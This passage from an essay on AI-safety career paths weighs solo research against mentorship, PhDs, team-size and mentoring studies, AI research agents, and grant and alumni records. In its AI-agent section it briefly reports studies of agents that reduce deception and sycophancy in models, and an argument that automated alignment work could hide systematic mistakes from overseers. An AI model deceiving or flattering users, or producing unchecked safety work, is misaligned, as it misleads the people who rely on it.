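The same author gives a small example of how slowly a solo researcher gets feedback on their judgement. They thought the workshop paper had a 70% chance of rejection, and it was accepted. They had earlier given an economics paper a 65% chance of acceptance, and the journal rejected it. The author concludes that both estimates were clearly wrong, but two papers are too few to tell, because someone with perfectly calibrated estimates would see both of these surprises about one time in ten (0.30 × 0.35).

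### Inheriting a mentor's blind spots

A mentor who thinks about a problem in the wrong way will pass that on. *ML Safety Research Advice* warns that people won't pursue original ideas if they give too much weight to older researchers' disapproval. It also advises against reading much into approval, which may only mean that an area is fashionable or crowded.

An invented example shows when a mentor's approval is useful. Suppose that 10 of a novice's 100 ideas are good, and that a mentor approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The mentor approves 7 good ideas and 18 bad ones, so 28% of the approved ideas are good. If each idea takes a month to test, a novice who tests only approved ideas finds a good one about every three and a half months, compared with every ten months without the mentor. Now suppose that the ideas come from a frame the mentor doesn't share, and that the mentor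 approves 20% of them whether they are good or bad. Then only 10% of the approved ideas are good, the same as without the mentor, and the novice has discarded eight of the ten good ones.

The first case probably describes most experimental projects that a beginner would propose. Wentworth worries about the second. Conceptual alignment work is hard to assign to either case. *A model of research skill* suggests that mentors are most valuable where other feedback is slowest, and feedback on conceptual work is very slow. A mentor would therefore be most useful in the area where the case for independence is strongest. But mentors also had to develop their taste through feedback. If the field has produced little evidence about which conceptual approaches work, a senior researcher may have strong opinions that are not much more accurate than a newcomer's.

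A partial solution is to learn from several people. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, recommend learning to predict the judgement and reasoning of as many good researchers as possible, including postdocs and senior students. They expect junior researchers to end up disagreeing with their advisers and see this as a sign of progress. It helps to rate your own ideas before hearing the mentor's ratings and then ask about the largest differences. You then learn the mentor's reasons and can reject the ones that seem bad.

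### How much work is a first paper?

Some people who teach newcomers to AI safety advise them against writing their first paper alone. They recommend a part-time programme such as SPAR, where a mentor supplies an interesting, solvable problem, teammates have complementary skills, and weekly meetings make it harder to abandon the project. They prefer this to private supervision by a senior scientist, because the newcomer would still do nearly all the work under that arrangement.

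Part of the argument is an estimate that a typical conference paper takes three juniors working 15–20 hours a week each, and a senior researcher contributing 2–5 hours a week, for about 17 weeks.

- Low estimate: (3 × 15 + 2) × 17 = 799 hours
- High estimate: (3 × 20 + 5) × 17 = 1,105 hours

At 40 hours a week, this is 20 to 28 weeks of work for one person, or about four and a half to six and a half months. People who use the estimate usually round it to six months, towards the top of the range. Each junior on the team contributes 255 to 340 hours, so a solo author does a little over three times as much work.

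A solo author saves time on meetings and coordination, and the estimate leaves out any time saved by AI coding agents. But it also treats everyone's hours as interchangeable, and a beginner can't replace the senior researcher's 34–85 hours by working longer. Although those hours make up only 4–8% of the total, they probably determine whether much of the remaining time is well spent.

The workshop paper described in *The leaky AI safety pipeline* is a rough check on these estimates. Two independent researchers needed eight months to produce it. By the author's account, about half of that time went to writing and some strategic mistakes. The post doesn't give their weekly hours, but if each worked 15 hours a week, the total was about 1,040 hours, close to the high estimate. Workshops also usually have a lower bar than the main conference. This is only one case, but it suggests that six months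 is not too pessimistic for a beginner. Many solo grants last about that long, so one bad choice of problem would be enough to produce the unfinished write-up Hobbhahn describes.

The same teachers also point to the author lists of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where most papers have at least four authors and very few have one or two. This shows how people usually work, but we can't tell whether solo papers do worse without knowing who wrote the rejected ones. NeurIPS (2025) reports 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances, or about 25%. Suppose that 100 accepted papers had a single author. If solo authors submitted 400 papers, they did as well as everyone else, but if they submitted 1,000, their acceptance rate was only 10%. Experienced researchers also write some of the solo papers, so we would learn little about novices even from the right comparison.

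People who advise against a solo first paper still recommend that beginners replicate published results and do small projects alone, as long as these take no more than a week or two. They warn mainly against solo projects that last longer than a month.

### Collaborators and reviewers as substitutes

Solo researchers can get some of the benefits of a team from a single collaborator. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* estimates that explaining your thinking to an invested collaborator provides about 80% of the calibration a mentor would normally give. This figure is a personal impression. It is plausible for mistakes that any careful listener could notice, such as a missing control or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but less plausible for mistakes that take knowledge of the field to spot. For example, two beginners may not know that someone tried their idea three years ago and it failed.

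Language models seem to be a poorer substitute for a collaborator. The same author reports losing significant time because the models reinforced flawed premises.

The author also describes peer review as a kind of free mentorship, and recommends submitting work even if rejection is likely. Reviewers do give detailed technical comments that are hard to get from friends or forum readers, but only after the work is finished, which is too late to stop someone from spending six months on the wrong problem. A ten-minute conversation with the same reviewer at the start might be more useful.

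### The case for a PhD

Gleave and colleagues think a PhD is usually the best training for a research lead, someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. The post mainly gives the views of Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI. He doesn't think most people in AI safety need a PhD, and says someone who wants to become very good at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a great team.

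The argument against solo work is again that it provides too little feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, whereas an adviser can respond to a new one every week, so the student gets feedback about 26 times as often. Gleave and colleagues think that most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. They accept that working without a mentor may be only a small disadvantage in mechanistic interpretability, where experiments are fast. A PhD also comes with three to five years of funding, enough time to try two or more risky agendas. Advisers have a reason to help because other academics judge them partly by their students' success.

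Some supervisors meet their students only once a month, which is below the minimum that Gleave and colleagues set. A MATS fellow who meets a mentor every week gets more attention, at least for three months. The most famous supervisors often have the least time. Differences between individual supervisors probably matter more than the difference between a university and a company. Applicants can privately ask a supervisor's current students how much help they get.

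Defenders of the PhD reply that even an ordinary adviser teaches students to compare a new method with a sensible baseline, repeat a training run with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. Researchers who never had close supervision often skip these steps.

Gleave and colleagues admit that a PhD does little to teach students whether a result matters for safety. Unless other people in the department care about alignment, students have to learn this elsewhere, for example through workshops or an internship with a safety team. Students may also lack computing power. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* was written by someone who quit their doctorate. They regularly thought of experiments but didn't run them because they assumed they couldn't get enough computing power. Solo researchers may have the same problem, although they can ask a funder for a computing budget.

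Many PhD students have mental health problems during their programme, often with limited support. Gleave and colleagues have the impression that independent researchers may be no better off, and that people in more structured jobs often do better.

### Is there enough time for a PhD?

Becoming a research lead typically takes about five years. Gleave and colleagues say that this looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much better to someone who expects it in ten. One reader of *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argued that a PhD that makes someone's research three times as good can be worth doing even if it halves the time they have left for research. Another reader pointed out that PhD students spend most of their time on research, so the years are not lost if their topic is relevant to safety.

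We can combine the two points. Let *T* be the number of years in which research will still be useful, and let a PhD take five of them. If the student produces a fraction *f* of their normal output during the PhD, the degree breaks even when it multiplies their later output by

(*T* − 5*f*) / (*T* − 5).

| Useful years left | Multiplier needed if the PhD years produce nothing useful | Multiplier needed if they are half as productive |
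|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The formula overstates the value of a PhD because it assumes that people who skip one never improve. The multiplier should compare the PhD with what they would have learned on a team or alone. A good PhD on a safety topic could plausibly be worthwhile with ten or more useful years, but with six or seven it would have to make someone several times as productive as the alternative would, and I wouldn't expect that of an average programme.

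### Learning to execute without learning to choose

A junior job is faster to start and better paid than a PhD, but it may not teach people to choose problems. According to Gleave and colleagues, industry labs often set agendas from the top down, so engineers get little chance to explore their own ideas. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well. Gleave and colleagues add that most research leads in industry seem to have PhDs. That may reflect whom companies prefer to hire as much as what a PhD teaches.

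Short programmes can have the same weakness. At SPAR, the mentor writes the proposal before the mentees apply, so a mentee can finish a good paper without any practice in deciding what it should be about. This is the most serious problem for the argument that people should join a team to develop taste.

Not choosing their own projects is less of a drawback for juniors who hear how the team makes its decisions. A junior who sits in on project meetings can write down which proposal they would choose, see what the team lead chooses and ask why. A few months later they also find out how the project went, without having to run it. A junior who only receives tasks learns much less. Before accepting a post, a candidate can ask whether juniors attend these meetings and when they may propose a project of their own.

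Gleave and colleagues suggest combining the paths. A year or two as a research contributor is a good way to learn engineering, and someone who starts a PhD with those skills can work independently sooner. They warn that the later pay cut feels much worse to people used to an industry salary.

### When no team makes an offer

Even if joining a team is the better choice, most applicants can't get onto one in a given year. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* describes about a dozen people its author knows who took a BlueDot course. Very few of them have since published peer-reviewed technical safety work. Many applied to selective fellowships such as MATS, and none got in. They said they gave up on research because they lacked mentorship and guidance. One person's acquaintances are not a representative sample, but their explanation fits the argument for teams. It also shows that advice to find a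 mentor doesn't much help someone who has already tried.

Newcomers in this position can look for a mentor outside the programmes. Prominent researchers get too many requests, so it is better to write to the first author of a recent paper, who is often a student or a new member of a team. A request for a short conversation about extending the paper is easier to accept than a request for supervision, and the conversation can lead to supervision if it goes well. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* describes its author's regret at not having written to the researchers whose papers the project built on. It also suggests that a less well-known academic in roughly the right area is good enough, and that someone from a different field can still help with strategy.

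An hour every other week adds up to 13 hours over a six-month grant. This is much less than the 34–85 hours a senior researcher would put into a team's paper, and it may be realistic to ask of a PhD student who likes the project. The best time to ask is before the grant application, when the mentor can still say the project is too big.

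## Studies of mentoring, team size and AI research agents

Advocates of solo work say that new ideas in science come from people outside large groups, while advocates of teams say that good mentors produce good scientists. Researchers have tested versions of both claims on publication records, but hardly any of the people in those records worked on alignment, and the records rarely show who worked without a supervisor.

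### Small teams and the disruption index

The best-known finding is that large teams develop existing ideas while small teams disrupt them. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analysed about 43 million journal articles, along with US patents and GitHub software projects. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) reports that the version published in Nature in 2019 covers 65 million works, and counts a team of up to three people as small.

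Wu and colleagues used the disruption index, which sorts later papers by what they cite:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. D ranges from 1, when later papers cite only the new paper because it has displaced the older work, to −1, when they always cite the two together. If 10 later papers cite only the new paper, 4 cite both and 6 cite only its references, D is (10 − 4) / 20 = 0.3, so the paper is mildly disruptive.

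As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for articles, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the 5% most cited articles, but their articles were 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Some of this difference arises because people who work alone do different kinds of science, but nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for topic and compared each author's work across teams of different sizes.

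The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. Engineering and computer science were among the consistent exceptions. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. Experimental alignment research is mostly machine learning, so it falls under the computer science exception.

Funding also seems to matter. Among articles from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from several large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that funding may commit a small team to its original plan. A solo alignment researcher who wants a grant must also persuade a funder with a plan. If funding has the same effect in alignment, living on savings may preserve more of the freedom that Wentworth values than a grant does.

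Recognition also comes later for small teams. Wu and colleagues scored papers on belated bursts of citations, and those by solo authors and pairs averaged four times the score of those by ten-person teams. This delay is a problem for someone who has to apply for another grant in six months.

None of this shows how novices perform. The solo authors include professors with decades of experience. Wu and colleagues left out articles with no citations, which were about a third of those in the main period. Projects that never became articles are also missing, including the unfinished write-ups that Hobbhahn considers the usual result of a solo grant.

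### Is the small-team advantage an artefact?

Critics have pointed out since 2019 that the index depends on how many references a paper has. In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that this dependence accounts for most of the small-team advantage. Larger teams cite more references, and a later paper is more likely to also cite something from a longer list.

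Suppose the paper in the example above cites ten more background references. Three of the ten papers that were counted as citing only the new paper also cite one of these, so they move from *F* to *B*. Another 20 papers cite the added references but not the new paper. *D* is now (7 − 7) / (7 + 7 + 26) = 0, although the discovery is the same.

Huang and Xie first reproduced the small-team advantage in about 47 million papers. They then randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until these had about as many as solo-authored papers. After this adjustment, disruption increased with team size. They don't claim to have shown that the number of references has a causal effect, because deleting references also changes which ones are left.

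They also proposed a measure that calculates the index against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The measure also identified recognised breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize-winning papers, better than the original index did. The prize-winning papers averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for ordinary papers from the same fields and decades.

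Lingfei Wu, the first author of the original study, replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). The reply uses the example of a 1995 paper that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, in sodium. Another group had just done this in rubidium, so the sodium paper extended an existing discovery. The original index gives the sodium paper −0.55, which fits work that extends a discovery, but the new measure gives it +0.61.

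A reference can only get a negative score if more than half of the papers that cite the new paper also cite that reference. If a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 40, the score for that reference can't be lower than (100 − 2 × 40) / 100 = +0.2. Most references of a famous paper are much less famous than the paper, so the paper's average score tends to be high whatever it contributed. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the original index classed as developing earlier work, the new measure classed 106 as disruptive.

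Much of this problem comes from giving every reference equal weight. Lin and colleagues report scores and rough citation counts for four of the sodium paper's twelve references. The plain average of the four scores is about +0.31, but the citation-weighted average is about −0.34. Huang and Xie define a citation-weighted version of their measure, though they use the unweighted one for their main results.

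Lin and colleagues also compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. At each count, teams were more likely than solo authors to write papers in the most developmental 5%. This supports the claim that large teams develop science, but it doesn't test the claim that matters for independent research, which is that small teams disrupt it.

Until someone resolves this dispute, newcomers shouldn't give the small-team result much weight. Even if it holds, it doesn't favour working alone over having a mentor, because a junior and a mentor who write a paper together are also a small team.

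### Good mentors or good students?

Studies of mentoring are closer to a newcomer's situation. In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) followed 22,601 researchers in four fields and checked who had written a paper with a top scientist, meaning one of the 5% most cited in the field, within three years of first publishing. Among juniors who did not stand out early for their output, citations or institution, 27.2% of those with such a coauthor were top scientists in the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 15.7% of those without one. Juniors in the top 10% on all three measures did equally well with or without such a coauthor.

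A gap like this can appear even if mentors teach nothing. Suppose strong juniors have a 30% chance of success and others have a 10% chance, whoever they work with. If 80% of the juniors who work with top scientists are strong, compared with 20% of other juniors, the success rates are 26% for those who work with top scientists and 14% for the others.

To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues matched pairs of juniors with few early citations. The juniors in each pair had similar institutions, output and citations in their first three years, but only one had a top coauthor.

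| Field | Matched pairs | Average citations in 20 years, with a top coauthor | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | 468 | 362 | 282 | 28% |
| Chemistry | 1,443 | 301 | 246 | 22% |
| Neuroscience | 1,602 | 383 | 326 | 18% |
| Physics | 1,362 | 394 | 288 | 37% |

The effect on becoming a top scientist is also smaller after controlling for early performance. The regressions give odds ratios between 1.14 and 1.19, which would raise a 15.7% chance to about 18%, well below 27%.

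Li and colleagues say they can't rule out that top scientists attract the best students, though they think the collaboration is the more plausible explanation. The juniors with a top coauthor also later wrote with other top scientists more often, so they may have gained contacts more than skill. The sample included only scientists who kept publishing for at least 20 years, so if mentors mainly help by stopping people from giving up, the study would miss most of the benefit.

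*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) addresses selection by matching mentors. Its data cover 37,157 mentors and protégés, with papers from 1960 to 2017. Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) explains the method. The researchers grouped mentors with equal citations, output, student numbers and institutional prestige. One mentor in each group later won a major scientific prize. The researchers counted only the students whom the future winners trained before the prize, since a famous winner attracts stronger applicants. They also used measures such as first jobs to check that students within a group were of similar ability.

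Students of future prizewinners were more likely to become stars. The review *Mentorship, memory, and honor* reports a two- to fourfold increase, while Kellogg Insight reports an almost sixfold increase. The lower range is safer to use because it also appears in the original paper's abstract.

This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of famous and ordinary supervisors, but it doesn't entirely rule out selection, because good students may recognise an exceptional researcher before a prize committee does. Students of future prizewinners also published less and received fewer citations than the others in their first ten years, and moved ahead only in the second decade. Brian Uzzi, one of the researchers, suggests that this is because more controversial work takes longer to gain acceptance. Some of the mentors may also have won their prizes by then, and their reputations may have helped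 their former students. Either way, the benefit would arrive too late for someone who thinks that alignment research matters mostly in the next ten years.

Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did best when they left their mentor's topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. This fits with learning from a mentor first and then choosing one's own questions. But people with good ideas of their own are the most likely to leave their mentor's topics, so the finding doesn't show that a mediocre researcher would gain by doing so.

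Experience with a particular journal seems to help too. Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, found that scientists rarely appear as senior author in a top multidisciplinary journal unless they have published there before. In high-impact journals, people who had first published as juniors later wrote papers with more impact, on average, than those by senior authors new to the journal. The effect was strongest in medicine and biology. Juniors may learn how to write for the journal, but editors may also trust familiar names, and the two effects can't be distinguished from author lists alone.

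Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues studied 18,856 biomedical researchers in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018) and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to the researchers' success than graduate mentors did. But everyone in the sample had completed both graduate and postdoctoral training, so the finding may not apply to someone who hasn't yet finished a first project.

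Some studies look back at the early careers of people who became prominent. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) examined the 100 most prominent researchers in each of eight fields. In several fields, more than 95% of them had at least one early advantage, such as a job at a top university or a prominent coauthor. We can't tell how much these advantages helped without knowing how many less successful researchers also had them.

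Most of these studies compare one kind of mentor or coauthor with another. The best figures comparing students with and without a mentor come from a meta-analysis of 166 studies, which *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* summarises. Mentored students did slightly better academically (an average correlation of 0.19) and were slightly less likely to drop out. If half of the students had a mentor and results followed a normal distribution, about 58% of the mentored students would be above the overall median, compared with 42% of the others. These figures may understate what a solo researcher misses, because the unmentored students still had courses and teachers. They may also overstate it, because keen students are more likely to find a mentor.

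### What AI agents can do without a supervisor

The scientists in these studies began their careers when running large experiments took other people or a lot of time. AI agents can now do much of that work. Two experiments published in the summer of 2026 tested how much they can do, with very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and saw the scores on several public benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Methods that damaged the small model's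 general abilities didn't count.

The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

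The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. In a second test, more relevant to mentoring, Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no measurable difference. But both sets of agents had read the same published research, so the test doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas entirely.

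The agents were not especially original. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which dominates the literature. However, a language model rated the agents' winning methods slightly more novel than the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard ideas that weren't novel enough, the agents' novelty ratings rose well above the human ones. The more novel method did better on a wider test of behaviour for one problem and worse for the other.

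The second experiment gave agents a much less specific goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in a table has shifted away from a model's assumptions. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

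The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to hit errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents' early ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the original authors, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Hobbhahn describes solo grants going in a similar way.

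The agents also got feedback from AI reviewers, as a solo researcher might from a chatbot. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the external reviewing tools. The human experts treated the poor choice of data as a central failing, while the AI reviews listed it among many minor complaints. A beginner who relies on AI reviews may get a good list of faults without learning which ones are serious enough to end the project.

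Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the questions. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models, and the results could differ within months.

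### Cheap engineering and scarce judgement

On one reading, these experiments favour juniors who work alone. By the lower estimate in the previous section, three juniors together spend 765 hours on a typical conference paper and a senior researcher spends 34. If agents did three quarters of the juniors' work, about 191 hours would remain, or five weeks' work for one person. Beginners could then finish several projects a year and find out more often whether their ideas worked, which would weaken the argument that solo researchers learn too slowly. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960 before computing costs, less than a third of BlueDot's average Rapid Grant.

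Alternatively, experienced judgement may become scarcer. If the senior researcher still needs 34 hours per paper, each hour of supervision covers 5.6 hours of junior work, down from 22.5. The same number of mentors could then support only a quarter as many junior hours. Senior researchers may also prefer to supervise agents, which are cheaper than junior staff.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic mistakes that both the agents and the people checking their work miss. These mistakes would create false confidence that a system is safe. A novice working alone with agents would struggle to notice them, though the argument applies to experts as well.

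The first reading fits problems that already have good benchmarks. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, guidance from experienced people added nothing measurable, so a junior researcher working alone might lose little by not having a mentor. But the agents didn't need the junior's help to choose a method either. People had chosen the problems and benchmarks, so a newcomer who wants to contribute would have to do more of that work. The second reading fits open-ended questions. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents needed someone to tell them that a test was too weak or that it was time to start again, which most beginners can't yet do reliably. On present evidence, agents make it easier to learn research skills alone, but they are a poor reason to take on an open-ended agenda without a mentor.

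Neither experiment included a junior researcher working with agents, so this conclusion is partly a guess. To test it directly, researchers could give juniors the same agents and question, and assign mentors to only half of the juniors.

### The missing controlled comparison

No published study appears to have randomly assigned new alignment researchers to work with or without supervision. Nor does anyone seem to have compared applicants just above and just below a programme's admission cut-off, who should be similar in ability.

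MATS could attempt the second kind of study, since it already has application data from five cohorts. Suppose it followed the 60 applicants just above the admission cutoff and the 60 just below it in one cohort, and 30% of those admitted later published a safety paper, compared with 20% of those rejected. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the same gap appeared across five cohorts, with 300 people on each side, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

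The study would face practical difficulties. Mentors at MATS rank applicants separately, so there is no single admission cutoff. Some rejected applicants work alone, but others join SPAR or another programme, or take ordinary jobs. The study would therefore measure the value of a MATS offer compared with whatever people did instead.

A funder could study the question more directly by randomly assigning mentors to people who already plan to work alone. It could take 200 new grantees, give half of them an hour with a mentor every other week for six months, and have reviewers assess everyone's work, including unfinished projects, without knowing who had a mentor. A trial of this size could detect a large effect, such as an increase from 20% to 40% in the share who produce something useful, but would probably miss an effect half that size. The 1,300 hours of mentoring would cost $195,000 at the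 $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers.

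## Grant records and alumni surveys

Nobody has run a controlled comparison, so the closest data on alignment newcomers come from the funders that paid them and the programmes that trained them. These funders and programmes had already selected the people in their records, and did not collect the data to compare solo work with teams. The records still give some idea of how often grants to individuals succeeded and how many people work alone after having a mentor.

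### Sempere's review of early LTFF grants

The LTFF funded individuals for years, but hardly anyone has published a systematic check of how the grants turned out. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere evaluated the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google and the two forums where people in the field post, and contacted few people directly. He then judged whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed.

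| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

On these figures, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Sempere puts the success rate at 30–40%, which is closer to those 11 grants' share of the money (41%). He could find little about six other grants, and if all six went well, the rate would be 74%. He first took the lack of information as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of the six, he found that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The six were larger than the rest, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000.

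Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He had also received $41,337 from the fund for his own independent research on forecasting and ways to improve the long-term future.

He published only two of his individual verdicts, one on a maker of videos about alignment and the other on a community centre in Moscow, though he showed the rest to some of the fund's managers. He thought that most of the grantees had made risky bets in good faith, and that a bad public review could hurt them or lead others to treat them poorly. His verdicts were also speculative, so he might have harmed someone by mistake. These are good reasons for keeping the verdicts private, but readers can't check what he counted as a failure.

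When a reader asked which kinds of grants had done well, he replied that individuals had done better than organisations, of which there were few, and that most individuals who pursued a research direction had visibly done well. The rest seemed to have had vaguer plans, though he admitted that he might be calling their plans vague because they failed. He also found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were much more successful. This supports Hobbhahn's view that a solo grant suits someone who has already learned to do research.

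Readers disagreed about what the overall rate meant. Sempere found it a little disappointing, while one commenter thought that so many successes showed the fund was not taking enough risk. Counting successes can't settle this, because nearly all of the value could come from a single grant, as it does from a few solo researchers in the earlier invented example of 100 people.

### What the grants paid for

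Sempere doesn't say how many of the grants were for independent alignment research. Most of his sample came from the second round, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists that round's 21 grants, worth $875,150 in total. Three of them clearly went to people working alone on their own alignment agendas. Each was for $30,000, so they made up about 10% of the money.

The fund described all three as independent "deconfusion" research, which tries to clarify basic concepts before anyone builds on them. One grantee drew on ecosystems and evolution to better understand how a system can explore safely or cope with changed conditions. Another wanted researchers to be able to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. The third worked on how to represent layers of abstraction, using tools from category theory and neuroscience. Wentworth thinks independence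 matters most for this sort of conceptual work.

The same fund manager recommended all three, partly because he learned a lot from talking to them. He had co-founded a company with one of them. He left judgments about the quality of the results to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment theory. Those judgments would tell us much more than a web search could, but they don't seem to be public.

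Several other grants in the round look like independent research at first glance, but had a different purpose:

- A third-year PhD student got $30,000 to spend more time on alignment. His income until then came from teaching.
- Someone about to start a PhD in machine learning got $10,000 for upskilling.
- A researcher who had just left an organisation got $30,000 to study AI forecasting and strategy. The manager who recommended the grant wanted them to have enough money to try out other organisations without having to rush.

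The round had between three and six grants for independent work, depending on which we count. We would learn very little even from three known results. If two of the three had succeeded, the 95% interval for the true success rate of such grants would still run from about 9% to 99%. Sempere's 48% is therefore a figure for the fund as a whole, including conferences, videos and established organisations.

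Grants in 2021 had a similar mix of purposes. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million, including $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research by someone moving over from theoretical computer science. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) report mentions $60,000 for independent study and a few special projects. The recipient had strong references and an impressive record of independent projects. Both recipients were already skilled at something else.

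### Hundreds of grants and no follow-up

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The share of applications funded rose from about 16% to 30%, so either the fund had lowered its standards or the applicants had improved. Either way, Sempere's results are a poor guide to the later grants.

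Anyone repeating his review would also have trouble finding the grantees. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants over 16 months, but 52 of the recipients asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. The next report, *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), anonymises 25 grantees and leaves out another 13. Some reasons for requesting privacy, such as a job the grantee hasn't yet left, probably affect how the projects turn out.

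Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, stopped requiring detailed reports on every round because applications were overwhelming the managers. When she stepped down, she said this had let the fund make more good grants, although the public learned less from them. Most managers worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, and usually only one looked closely at each application. Grantees therefore got money and time but couldn't expect supervision from their funder.

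Bergal still thought the fund had done well overall. Only two of the seven public grants she named as great went to alignment researchers. The others supported a prediction market, a podcast, a video maker, a forecasting tournament and MATS. Individual research did sometimes produce visible results. The fund gave one researcher $40,000 every six months for two years, after which his team published interpretability results similar to some that Anthropic published later. But this took four stipends, totaling $160,000, while most newcomers who plan to work alone are thinking of a single stipend.

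The fund's staff said they were preparing retrospective evaluations of upskilling grants with outside groups, but none seems to have appeared. The nearest substitute is a quick check described on a forum by someone who spent less than 20 minutes looking up about 18 people with early-career grants. At least 14 were doing relevant work, and the poster couldn't tell what the other four were doing. That puts the share between 78% and 100%, which is impressive, but "relevant" included work on effective altruism and other catastrophic risks. The check also doesn't show how many worked alone, or how many would have ended up in the same place without the grant.

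Organisations that direct donors' money have assessed the fund too. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that its research team had assessed the LTFF and relied on its recommendations from 2023. Trust in a grantmaker's judgement is weaker evidence than a record of what its grantees produced. EA Funds plans to provide better evidence for the Transformative AI Fund through quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. EA Funds warns donors that most of the grants will achieve little or nothing and that it relies on an occasional large success.

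### MATS alumni in 2024

MATS has published more about its participants than any other programme of its kind. In the first half of 2024, it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied.

Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model is not aligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since taking part in MATS, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

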